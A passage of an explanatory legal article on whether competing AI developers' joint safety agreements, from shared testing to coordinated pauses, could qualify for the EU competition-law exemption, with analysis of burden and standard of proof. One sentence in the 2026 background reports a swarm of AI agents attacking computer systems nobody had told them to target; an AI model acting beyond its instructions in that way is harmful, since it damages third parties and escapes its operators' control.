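# Proving that a joint AI safety agreement lowers catastrophic risk under EU competition law

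## The exemption rule and the AI safety agreements it would apply to

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, but exempts those that do enough good to make up for the harm. Companies usually invoke the exemption for ordinary commercial benefits such as cheaper production or a better product. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for competitors to coordinate on slowing the development of their most capable systems so that safety work could keep up. A joint safety agreement is any agreement between competing AI developers that is meant to reduce the risks of their systems. Its main benefit may be a lower chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the developers would have to prove that benefit to rely on the exemption.

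### The prohibition and the exemption

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between firms, decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) if they may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". One of the Article's examples, agreements that limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment, fits AI closely. An agreement that breaches the prohibition is void. The European Commission, which enforces the rule alongside national authorities, can fine each participant up to 10% of its yearly turnover, and customers can sue for damages. The prohibition also covers American developers if they carry out the agreement in the EU or if its effects there are foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

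A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful to competition by its nature that the authority need not show its actual effects. Price fixing is the standard example. For other agreements, the authority has to examine the effects by comparing competition under the agreement with what it would have been without it (the counterfactual).

An agreement can restrict competition "by object" even if the parties also pursue legitimate aims. The EU's Court of Justice held this in 2008 in a case about Irish beef processors, who planned to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter because it had too many plants. The Commission applied the same category to technology in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler had reported the cartel and paid no fine. An agreement between AI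 developers to hold back a technology would also limit technical development, although they would consider that technology dangerous, whereas the carmakers' technology would have made their products cleaner.

Article 101(3) contains the exemption. An agreement has to meet all four of its conditions:

1. The agreement must improve the production or distribution of goods, or promote technical or economic progress. Competition lawyers call this objective benefit an efficiency gain.
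2. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. In the Commission's reading, the benefit must at least make up for what the restriction costs them.
3. Every restriction must be indispensable. If the firms could achieve the same benefit with a milder agreement, or each on its own, the exemption fails.
4. The agreement must not allow the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

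Any type of agreement can qualify for the exemption in principle, even a restriction by object. American law is stricter. Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they condemn a narrow group outright, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that an agreement to pause AI development could fall into that group, since it is in form an agreement between competitors to limit output. Even a court that did weigh benefits and harms might refuse to consider a safety argument. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding on public safety grounds, the US Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the statute. Under Article 101 the developers could at least make their safety case, though they might not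 be able to prove it.

### Self-assessment since 2004

For four decades, companies that wanted an exemption notified their agreement to the Commission, which alone could grant one. Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since May 2004, ended that system. A restrictive agreement is now lawful if it meets the four conditions and unlawful if it fails any of them, with no prior decision needed. Firms therefore assess their own agreements. If challenged, they must prove to the Commission, a national authority or a court that the four conditions are met.

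Developers who would like permission before making an agreement have no right to it. Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to declare, on its own initiative and in the EU's public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. The Commission can also answer novel questions in an informal guidance letter, but firms are not entitled to one and it does not bind a court. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, is therefore nearly right to conclude that Europe has no waiver to grant. Constantin adds that the only soft safe harbour the Commission has since written for standards between competitors concerns sustainability.

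The Commission also still exempts whole categories of agreement by regulation. One of these block exemptions covers joint research and development. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the Commission's view that such work is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Developers who research safety methods together might use the exemption if their combined market share is low enough. It would do little for developers who agree to hold products back, because it generally excludes agreements that limit output.

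So a group of developers would have to decide on the day they sign whether their agreement is lawful. An authority or a court might not rule on it until years later, after a pause of a few months had ended.

### Three types of joint safety agreement

How much the developers would have to prove depends on how much competition they give up. They give up the least when they agree to test one another's models or design tests together, and to tell one another about failures and near misses, because each remains free to decide what to release and when. Felstead (2025) gives two reasons for such agreements. A second laboratory may find dangerous behaviour that the first has missed, and developers can avoid repeating a competitor's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include both companies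 as well as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, has a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. The main legal risk is that developers might share more than safety information, since detailed test results can reveal how strong a rival's next model is and when it will be ready. With safeguards against that, an agreement of this type may not restrict competition at all, in which case it needs no exemption.

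A common safety threshold for release goes further. The developers agree that none of them will put a model on the market until it has passed a defined test, though they can still compete to build the better model and to pass the test sooner. Such a threshold resembles an industry standard, and the Commission's guidelines are fairly lenient towards standards if anyone can take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and compliance is voluntary. The last condition is a problem because a threshold that developers may ignore under commercial pressure would do little for safety, while a binding one falls outside the guidelines' general assurance for standards.

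The most restrictive type of agreement is a coordinated pause, in which competitors stop developing or releasing certain models for a time. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett made the most developed proposal, which Felstead describes in a 2026 article. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the dangerous capability, find ways to contain it, and resume work once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

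The more firmly the laboratories commit to this scheme, the greater their legal exposure. If each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little basis for a competition law objection. Alternatively, each laboratory could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a formal agreement between the laboratories, which carries the most legal risk, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product. The analysis concerns US law, but one point also applies to Article 101. The commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defectors that make a pause work are also the best evidence that the competitors have made an agreement.

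No EU court has ruled on a pause of this kind. The Irish beef case suggests that an authority would at least consider treating it as a restriction by object. If the authority treated it that way, the developers would depend on the exemption from the start.

### The 2026 calls for coordination

Until 2026 this was largely a question for academics. That June, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system designing and building its own successor. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone would only change who is in front, and that a worthwhile pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each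 able to verify that the others had stopped.

In July more than a thousand people who work at AI laboratories asked the US government for a mechanism to pace development, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports. Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made a proposal of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems now help to build their successors, and that a recent incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack, could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed three steps:

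- Each company gives outside evaluators access much like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination in the second step are "legally challenging" and will need government support. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), he wanted the US government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

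OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that frontier AI development needed to be paced and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He did not think OpenAI had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Within days, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Lehane compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

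A general antitrust waiver looks unlikely in the United States. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that he would never give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. According to Kitson, a narrower proposal by two other senators would exempt sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. That might help with incident reports, but it would not cover an agreement on a threshold or a pause.

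On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent other paying subscribers, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. They allege that Amodei publicly proposed an agreement and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly accepted it, most of them within hours (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and it cites the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

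The plaintiffs complain that the companies replaced individual responsibility with collective restraint, when a competitive market would have produced responsible progress. (The EU's competition chief has also taken the view that competition reduces AI risk.) The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake and, as Huamani notes, they do not object if a company slows down on its own. They claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same each month while the models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They concede that the effect has not yet appeared in any product, because development cycles last months.

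By 3 October 2026 the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had answered yet and the court had not certified a class. According to Levine, the companies' responses are due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December.

Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and outlines a law that would include speed limits on self-improvement. A statutory duty would remove much of the competition problem, because firms complying with it would not be acting on an agreement among themselves. The EU already has some such duties. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. But each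 provider owes these duties separately, and none requires a developer to wait for its rivals. Developers that want to wait together therefore need an agreement, and Article 101 applies to it.

### An example: three developers and a three-month delay

Suppose three competing developers sell their models in the EU. They agree to hold back any model above a set capability level until it has passed tests they run jointly. The tests and the repairs that follow delay each release by about three months. The developers believe the agreement lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

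The three developers' agreement combines shared testing with a common threshold for release, and it works like a short pause for models above the threshold. Consumers lose out by getting each new model about three months later than they otherwise would, much as the subscribers in *Buist* say they are paying for slower progress. An authority might call the agreement a restriction by object, because it limits when competitors may sell, or it might examine the effects of the delay first. If it finds a restriction by either route, the developers need the exemption.

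Some of the conditions would lead to familiar arguments. On indispensability, the authority would ask why each developer could not test its own models and wait for the results, and the developers would answer that any one of them that waited alone would lose sales to the others. On the elimination of competition, they could point out that they still compete on price, quality and every model below the threshold, though that answer is weaker if the three make up most of the market. The argument over the efficiency gain would be less familiar, because nobody can point to a cheaper or better product that came out of the agreement. If the agreement works, no catastrophe happens, but in all likelihood none would have happened during those three months anyway.

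## Who must prove what under Regulation 1/2003

A court could hear all the evidence about the three developers' agreement and still not know whether it lowered the chance of a catastrophe. The court must decide the case anyway, and Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003 determines who loses when a point remains unproved. Whoever alleges an infringement, whether an authority or a private claimant, must prove that the agreement restricts competition, and firms that rely on the exemption must prove its four conditions.

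Kalintiri (2015) points out in *The Allocation of the Legal Burden of Proof in Article 101 TFEU* that nothing in the wording of Article 101 requires this division. Under the old notification system, Advocate General Lenz, an adviser to the Court of Justice, argued that the Commission had to investigate the facts itself and could not make firms prove that they met the conditions. But the EU's courts have endorsed the division, so developers have to plan on that basis.

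Firms that rely on a block exemption only need to show that their agreement meets its requirements, not the four conditions themselves, as Bailey explains in *Reinvigorating the Role of Article 101(3) Under Regulation 1/2003*. The three developers are unlikely to benefit from a block exemption, because they agree to hold products back.

### How the burden works during a case

"Burden of proof" can mean two duties. The legal burden is the duty to prove a point, and whoever bears it loses if the point remains unproved. It stays with the same party throughout the case. The evidential burden is the duty to answer the other side's evidence, and it can move back and forth between the parties.

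The Court of Justice set out the rule in *Aalborg Portland*, a 2004 judgment about a cement cartel. If one side's evidence calls for an explanation or justification from the other side and none is given, a court may conclude that the first side has proved its point.

In the developers' case, the exchange might go like this:

1. The Commission sets out to prove the restriction. It produces the agreement and internal emails suggesting that one model was ready in March but went on sale in June. This evidence has to support a "firm conviction" that an infringement took place, and any doubt benefits the developers.
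2. The developers try to discredit that evidence. They do not have to prove a rival account, but a bare denial is not enough. In the words of another Advocate General, Juliane Kokott, a firm has to show "in detail" why the Commission's information is inaccurate, worthless as evidence or no basis for its conclusions. The developers might show that in March the model was still failing its own developer's tests.
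3. If the Commission proves the restriction anyway, the developers file their evidence for the exemption. Suppose the joint tests found dangerous behaviour that the model's own developer had missed, and the developer repaired it before release. The developers submit the test reports, and experts explain how such behaviour could have led to a catastrophe.
4. The Commission now has to answer. It might argue that the developer would have found the fault in its own later tests, or that the repair took two weeks and did not justify a three-month delay. It only has to cast doubt on the developers' case, not prove that the agreement left the risk unchanged.
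5. The developers reply, and the exchange continues until neither side has anything to add. If the court still cannot tell whether the agreement meets the conditions, the developers lose.

If the Commission ignored the test reports in the fourth step, the court could treat the developers' point as proved, but only as far as the reports support it. The reports might establish that joint testing catches faults that a single developer misses. The developers would still have to prove with other evidence that those faults would have caused a catastrophe.

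The Commission also risks losing on appeal if it disregards what firms submit, because the EU's courts check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation. But the courts allow the Commission, unlike the firms, some discretion in weighing an agreement's advantages against its disadvantages.

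MasterCard argued that uncertainty about whether an exemption applies should count in a firm's favour, just as uncertainty about the infringement does. Advocate General Mengozzi advised the Court of Justice that evidence which merely creates uncertainty is not enough for an exemption. The Court dismissed MasterCard's argument as inadmissible, without settling the question. The answer could decide a case about a safety agreement, because the evidence on either side may produce only uncertainty.

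### When the restriction is by object

If an agreement restricts competition by object, the Commission's task is easier, but the developers must still prove benefits that at least make up for the harm to consumers, even though nobody has measured that harm.

In an effects case, the Commission's comparison with the counterfactual may not quantify the harm in euros, but the developers can use its findings on which models would have come out sooner, how much better they would have been, and whether prices would have differed. In an object case, the developers may have no such findings to use.

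The developers could estimate the harm themselves. They know their own sales and release plans, but they have an obvious interest in a low figure. The Commission could criticise their estimate without offering its own, because it does not bear the legal burden on this point. Alternatively, the developers could try to show that the benefit exceeds even the highest plausible estimate of the harm. Suppose reasonable estimates of what the delay costs consumers range from €50 million to €500 million. Developers who can prove a benefit of €100 million might win or lose, depending on which estimate the court accepts. If they could prove a benefit of €600 million, they would not need to settle on an estimate, but they would have to prove a much larger benefit.

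A by-object finding concerns the kind of agreement the firms made, not how much harm it does. A short delay to a few models could do consumers little harm even if agreements of that kind are usually harmful. A court might still wrongly assume from the finding that the harm is large, so developers have good reason to collect evidence on the harm from their agreement as well as on its benefit.

Before they get to the exemption, the developers could argue that their agreement is not a restriction by object. Kalintiri lists many judgments in which the EU's courts considered an agreement's benefits for competition under Article 101(1), including a 1986 case on franchising and a 2011 case on English football broadcasting. Such benefits can take an agreement outside the prohibition or oblige the authority to examine its effects. The Commission still bears the legal burden at this stage, so the developers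 get the benefit of any doubt.

The joint test reports might therefore be more useful here than under the exemption. A credible purpose other than restricting competition might be enough for the tests to avoid the by-object label, and the developers would not have to prove that a catastrophe had become less likely. But this argument could easily fail, because the courts have considered benefits only in a general way at this stage, and in the Irish beef case the Court of Justice held that legitimate aims are relevant only under Article 101(3).

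### Kalintiri's criticism of the rule

Kalintiri thinks Article 2 is less clear than it looks because it splits up a single question, whether the agreement harms consumers on balance. In its guidelines, the Commission describes an agreement whose benefits offset its harm as good for competition on balance. Any doubt about the benefits is therefore also a doubt about whether the agreement does harm overall. Yet firms get the benefit of the doubt under Article 101(1) but not under Article 101(3).

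On one reading of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission must prove an agreement's harms and the firms must prove its benefits. Kalintiri objects that the courts already consider some benefits when they decide whether there is a restriction. She also warns that, under this reading, the Commission could condemn an agreement without anyone examining its benefits. That risk matters more for agreements with both substantial harms and substantial benefits than for ordinary cartels, which economists broadly agree seldom have benefits.

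Alternatively, the Commission might have to consider some of the benefits to consumers itself, leaving firms to prove any others, such as savings from producing on a larger scale. Kalintiri finds little support for this approach in the case law. It would also give less weight to gains in productivity and innovation merely because they are considered only as part of a defence. Under either approach, the developers would probably have to prove that their agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe, since a lower risk is not a benefit to competition.

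Kalintiri's other argument rests on the presumption of innocence, which the EU's courts apply to competition cases that can end in heavy fines. On the usual understanding, a defendant may have to prove a defence, but only on the balance of probabilities (more likely true than not). Kalintiri argues that meeting this standard can never be enough for firms. The Commission must prove the harm to the level of a firm conviction, so she thinks firms need at least equally convincing proof that the agreement's benefits outweigh it.

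This second argument is weaker because how certain a harm is does not determine how large it is. A court can, without contradiction, be firmly convinced that a three-month delay harmed consumers and find it more likely than not that the safety benefit outweighed that harm. In an object case, the Commission may not have tried to show how large the harm was.

Kalintiri proposes interpreting Article 2 so that firms bear only an evidential burden on the exemption. They would have to describe the benefits and produce the evidence they have, and the Commission would then have to prove that the agreement does not qualify. She believes this would not require an amendment, but that is optimistic because Article 2 gives firms the burden of *proving* that the conditions are met, and the courts have applied that wording literally.

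If the courts adopted her interpretation, it could decide the outcome for many safety agreements. Developers might also invoke the principle of proportionality, under which nobody should have to prove something that is impossible or extremely difficult to prove. But moving the legal burden would not make the proof any easier, because the Commission would then have to show that an agreement did *not* sufficiently reduce a risk that nobody can measure precisely. When the evidence is inconclusive, the choice of which side loses depends on whether it is worse to prohibit a useful agreement or to allow a harmful one.

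### Should firms bear the burden?

The usual argument for leaving the burden of proof on firms is that they have the information. The developers hold the test results, the records of near misses and the unreleased models. They also chose the terms of their agreement and could have started collecting evidence before signing it, whereas an authority has to investigate from outside.

Competitors could also abuse a rule that required them only to put forward some evidence of a safety benefit. They could agree to delay expensive new products for their own profit and present the delay as a precaution. The authority would then have to disprove the safety claim every time.

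Kalintiri accepts that firms are better informed, but argues that this only justifies making them hand over their evidence, not ruling against them whenever the evidence is inconclusive. AI developers' advantage is also incomplete. They know how their models behave in tests, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on what attackers, governments and other developers do, and developers may have no better evidence about that than the authority has.

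The main argument against leaving the burden on firms is that it discourages useful cooperation, particularly when the benefits are spread widely. Nearly everyone gains from a lower risk of catastrophe, including people who never use AI and people outside the EU. The developers receive only a small part of that benefit but bear all the losses from the delay and any fine, so a modest legal risk might make them give up an agreement that would be good for society. Widely spread benefits are also harder to use as a defence. The Commission's guidelines generally require the benefits to outweigh the harm within the same market, so protecting people who do not buy the developers' products might not count.

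Bailey found in 2016 that authorities and courts had rejected the Article 101(3) exemption in virtually every case that considered it. The Commission had not adopted any decision declaring that an agreement met the four conditions since Regulation 1/2003 took effect, and national authorities have no power to adopt one. Another competition lawyer, Alfonso Lamadrid, had already written of the "slow death" of Article 101(3).

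These figures may overstate the burden, since authorities have little reason to pursue agreements that clearly qualify. But they mean firms have hardly any examples of sufficient proof. Bailey wants the Commission to choose suitable cases and publish reasoned decisions that apply the exemption. One such decision on a safety agreement could help AI developers a lot, without any change to Article 2.

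The case for keeping the legal burden of proof on firms is strongest for a coordinated pause, where consumers could lose the most and competitors would have the most to gain from a false safety claim. It is weaker for shared testing, which does consumers little harm.

### Private damages claims

Article 2 also applies when customers sue in a national court. If European subscribers brought a claim like *Buist*, they would have to prove that the developers had made an agreement that restricts competition. The developers would then have to prove that the agreement qualified for the exemption.

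Subscribers would not have to prove the infringement themselves if the Commission had already found one, because a national court cannot contradict its decision. A 2014 EU directive also creates a presumption that cartels cause harm, which defendants can rebut. If the court classed the delay as a cartel, the subscribers would not have to prove that it harmed somebody, but they would still have to show how much they themselves had lost.

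Kalintiri's presumption of innocence argument has no force in these cases, because the presumption does not apply in civil proceedings and a private claimant can neither investigate like an authority nor impose a fine. Her argument that Article 2 splits a single question would still apply. If a court accepted it, the subscribers would have to prove that the safety benefits did not make up for the harm, which few individuals could do. Kalintiri expects little practical difficulty, because most damages claims concern cartels and the parties usually argue about the amount of harm, not about benefits. In a claim over an AI safety agreement, however, the benefits would be central to the defence.

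The burden of proving the exemption can also fall on a claimant. Suppose one of the three developers breaks the agreement by releasing its model early, and the other two sue it for breach of contract. That developer could argue in its defence that the contract is void under Article 101. It would have to prove the restriction, because it alleges the infringement. The two claimants would then have to prove all four conditions for the exemption. Developers who cannot prove their safety case therefore cannot rely on a court to enforce the agreement.

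### The planned reform of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission is revising the Regulation but will probably leave the burden of proof unchanged. It completed an evaluation in September 2024 and held a public consultation from July to October 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Antitrust procedural rules* (2025), digitisation has strained procedures designed for paper-based investigations, and parallel enforcement by the Commission and national authorities could work better. In its call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) named two main areas for reform, its own procedures and the risk of fragmented enforcement, neither of which concerns who must prove the exemption.

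According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and consult the European Parliament late that year, and member states would agree on the text from 2027. It is unclear whether the Commission has kept to that timetable. Even if it has, developers who sign an agreement in 2026 will have to rely on Article 2 as it stands.

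## How certain a claimed benefit must be

Under Regulation 1/2003, developers who claim that their agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe must prove it, but the regulation doesn't say how convinced a court must be. The EU's courts have therefore developed a standard of proof, mostly in cases about medicines, payment cards and football.

*The Standard and the Burden of Proof in Competition Law Cases* (2024), a note from the European Union to the OECD, distinguishes how probable a claim has to be from how good the evidence for it has to be. For the exemption, the benefit only has to be more likely than not, but this has to be shown with convincing evidence, which firms have usually failed to provide. Both requirements appear in a case about the price of medicines in Spain.

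### GlaxoSmithKline's forecast

In 1998 the drug maker Glaxo Wellcome, which soon became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), changed its terms for Spanish wholesalers. Spain capped the prices of medicines its health system paid for, and prices were higher in some other countries, particularly the United Kingdom. Wholesalers could therefore profit by buying in Spain and reselling in Britain, a practice known as parallel trade. Junod notes in *An End to Parallel Imports of Medicines* that the pound had also risen by about 30% against the peseta, which made the trade more attractive. Under the new terms, GSK charged the capped price only for medicines that stayed in Spain, and a higher price for exports. The agreement covered 82 medicines, and 75 wholesalers signed it.

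GSK notified the agreement to the Commission under the old system and asked for an exemption. It argued that parallel trade reduced the profits that funded its research, so less parallel trade would let it spend more on research and develop more new medicines. It submitted economic studies in support.

The Commission refused in 2001. It reasoned that restricting competition tends to raise a firm's earnings, so if extra profit were enough, every restrictive agreement by a company that does research would meet the first condition. GSK was also free to spend the money on something else. Junod agrees and points out that drug companies can use extra profits for executive pay or dividends, and can fund more research by cutting their advertising. Members of a price-fixing cartel could make GSK's argument too. The Commission's 2004 guidelines use almost the same claim as an example of a benefit too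 indirect to count.

GSK challenged the decision. The Court of First Instance (2006), now the General Court, agreed that the terms restricted competition but annulled the Commission's refusal to grant an exemption. It held that the Commission had not considered all of GSK's factual arguments and economic evidence and had not properly supported its own conclusions. According to Junod, the judges called the Commission's observations on research "fragmentary". She finds this harsh, because the Commission had explained in detail why it rejected the claim, and she thinks the court asked for an analysis that only economists could provide.

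The court found that the Commission had rejected GSK's claim without good enough reasons, but did not find that the claim was true. The Commission appealed, arguing that the court was wrong to require a firm to show only that efficiency gains were probable.

The Court of Justice dismissed that appeal in October 2009. *Tougher Article 81(1) EC, Laxer Article 81(3) EC* (Chillin'Competition, 2009) quotes the main passages. A firm must show "by means of convincing arguments and evidence" that it meets the conditions for an exemption. The benefit must be appreciable and objective, and it must make up for the harm to competition. Not every gain to the firms counts. But an exemption for a future period may require a forecast, so it is enough if the Commission is convinced that the benefit is "sufficiently likely". The Commission may have to consider whether the agreement seems more likely than not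 to bring appreciable advantages.

In his Chillin'Competition article, Nicolas Petit took the judgment to mean a standard of 51 to 49. The European Union reads it the same way in its note to the OECD.

### What became of GSK's request

The judgments returned GSK's request to the Commission, but GSK withdrew it on 26 January 2010. According to the General Court (2018), the company wanted to avoid needless expense. It had made the request in 1998, market conditions had changed since then, and it had not used the pricing scheme after October 1998, when the Spanish competition authority suspended it. The scheme had run for seven months and, according to Junod, had earned GSK an extra £13 million.

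A European association of parallel traders, which had complained about GSK's dual-pricing scheme in 1999, asked the European Commission to decide whether GSK's agreement qualified for the exemption. In *Case AT.36957* (2014), the Commission rejected the complaint because the conduct had ended long ago, it had no lasting effects, and national courts and authorities could handle the matter. The General Court upheld that decision in 2018. Wolters Kluwer reports in *EU General Court Confirms European Commission's Discretion to Dismiss Dual-Pricing Complaint* that the court held the Commission did not have to decide whether the agreement qualified.

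So twenty years after GSK made its request, nobody had ruled on whether the extra profit would have led to enough new research. The law firm Skadden (2018) concluded that it was still unclear how the exemption applies to dual pricing. The leading judgment on the standard of proof therefore does not show a firm meeting it. AI developers also could not end a case as GSK did, because they would have no request to withdraw. They could still face fines and damages claims after their agreement had ended.

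The weak point in GSK's argument was that nothing obliged the company to spend the money on research. A safety agreement could have the same weakness. If three developers agree only to delay their releases by three months, each can use the time for safety work, for marketing or for training its next model. Their claim is stronger if the agreement specifies the tests they will run together and requires them to fix the problems they find before release.

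### Convincing evidence of a probable benefit

A court can require convincing evidence of a benefit that only has to be more likely than not, because it can be convinced that the benefit is probable without being convinced that it will occur.

Suppose the three developers claim that joint testing will find serious faults in their next model that its own developer would miss. If an expert puts the chance at 60% based only on experience, the figure is above one half, but the court has little reason to believe it. If the developers had already tested 20 comparable models together and found such faults in 12 of them, the figure would be the same, but the court could check it. The court would still have questions, such as whether the new model resembles the old ones, but it would not need proof that the tests will find a fault this time.

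The 2009 judgment is hard to reconcile with Kalintiri's view that proof on the balance of probabilities can never be enough for firms. It leaves a question about timing, because the Court was dealing with a request for an exemption in advance, whereas today a court may not assess the forecast until years later, when it knows more than the firms did.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the exemption applies only while the agreement meets the four conditions, so firms can lose it if the facts change. But if carrying out the agreement is irreversible, the assessment depends only on the facts when the firms carried it out. The guidelines give the example of a joint research project for which each partner has given up its own project. Developers could argue that a three-month release delay is also irreversible, since nobody can give consumers that time back. The European Union also states that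 antitrust analysis should take an "ex-ante perspective" even when the conduct is over, although it bases this on an opinion about the abuse of a dominant position.

The benefit would remain uncertain even in hindsight. If the delay ends without a catastrophe, the court still has to estimate what would have happened without the agreement.

### MasterCard and the missing data

When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank pays an interchange fee to the customer's bank and passes the cost on to the shop. MasterCard set the default fee for the banks in its network. In December 2007 the Commission decided that these fees set a minimum for what shops had to pay and so restricted price competition. It was not persuaded that the fees produced efficiencies that could justify the restriction (Brick Court Chambers, 2014).

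MasterCard argued that the fees made the whole system work better by helping to pay for a period of free credit, which encouraged more people to carry cards, and for the guarantee that shops would get their money. According to Mondaq's *General Court Hands Down MasterCard Judgement*, the General Court accepted in 2012 that, in general, moving revenue between the two sides of a payment system may create efficiencies. But MasterCard had no empirical evidence that its own fees benefited shops, which bore most of the cost. The European Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014).

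The General Court did not examine the benefits to cardholders because it reasoned that those benefits alone could not make up for the harm to shops. The law firm MLGTS called this a major setback for consumers, because a card system serves two groups of customers and the court considered only one. AI developers may have less trouble on this point, because the people who pay for AI models, whom a delay would harm, would also benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, like everyone else.

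MasterCard's theory had some basis. A shop gains from the fee if it leads a customer to pay by card instead of with cash that would cost the shop more to handle, and loses if the customer would have used the card anyway. Economic theory covers both cases, but finding out how many customers fall into each requires data.

British retailers, including Sainsbury's and Asda, later sued MasterCard and Visa over the same kind of fees, and the UK Supreme Court decided the appeals in 2020. Regulation 1/2003 lets national law set the standard of proof in national courts, as long as it is compatible with the general principles of EU law. In English civil cases, that standard is the balance of probabilities. The card companies complained that the Court of Appeal had in effect raised it by demanding robust analysis and cogent empirical evidence.

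The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the ordinary standard applied, but that meeting it takes empirical evidence when the claim is about complicated economic effects. The card companies had to show that the fees gave banks an incentive to promote cards, that people then used them more, and that shops gained more from this than they paid. A judge cannot tell from theory alone whether all of that is more likely than not. The ruling does not bind EU courts, but its reasoning fits the EU judgments well.

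AI developers making an argument like MasterCard's would say that more testing generally makes AI safer. A court could accept that and still reject their defence. They would need evidence from their own agreement, such as which faults the joint tests found, whether the model's developer had already missed them, and whether the repairs worked. MasterCard had many past payments to study. The developers can collect data on faults, but they have no record of catastrophes that would let them compare outcomes with and without an agreement.

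### Proving the size of the benefit

In December 2023 the Court of Justice returned to the exemption in *European Superleague*. A group of leading football clubs wanted to start a new competition, which the governing bodies FIFA and UEFA had to approve first under their own rules. A Madrid court asked whether those rules were compatible with EU competition law. The Court of Justice considered them a restriction by object because they lacked adequate criteria to ensure that FIFA and UEFA used their power fairly. It left the Madrid court to decide whether FIFA and UEFA could prove all four conditions for the exemption, again with convincing arguments and evidence.

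The Court also explained that the first condition requires firms to prove the existence and size of the efficiency gains, and to show that the gains make up for the harm to competition.

Suppose a court is 90% sure that the three developers' delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by some amount, but only 30% sure that it lowers the risk enough to justify the loss to consumers. The developers would probably lose the case, because they would have proved that their agreement does some good but not that it does enough.

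The Court of Justice applied the exemption's conditions to football again in October 2024, in a case about the player Lassana Diarra. FIFA's rules could make a player's new club jointly liable for compensation if he had left his old club without just cause. The Court again required convincing proof of all four conditions. It also indicated that the rules were too sweeping to be indispensable, whatever benefits FIFA might prove. A pause on every model above some threshold, including models nobody considers dangerous, could fail for the same reason.

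### Predictions in merger control

EU courts have more experience with predictions in merger cases, because the Commission usually has to decide whether a merger will harm competition before any harm can occur. The Commission must prove its prediction in those cases, whereas firms must prove their own under Article 101(3), so the merger judgments can guide developers only by analogy.

*Tetra Laval* is the main judgment on long chains of cause and effect. Tetra Laval dominated the market for drinks cartons and wanted to own Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger in 2001 because it feared that Tetra would use its position in cartons to make customers take Sidel's machines too, and that Sidel would eventually dominate its own market. For that to happen, Tetra would have needed the power and the incentive to pressure its customers, enough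 customers would have had to give in, and Sidel's rivals would have had to fail to respond.

The General Court annulled the prohibition, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2005. The Court of Justice held that the chains of cause and effect in such a case are "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", so the quality of the Commission's evidence is particularly important.

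A safety claim can have just as many steps. For example:

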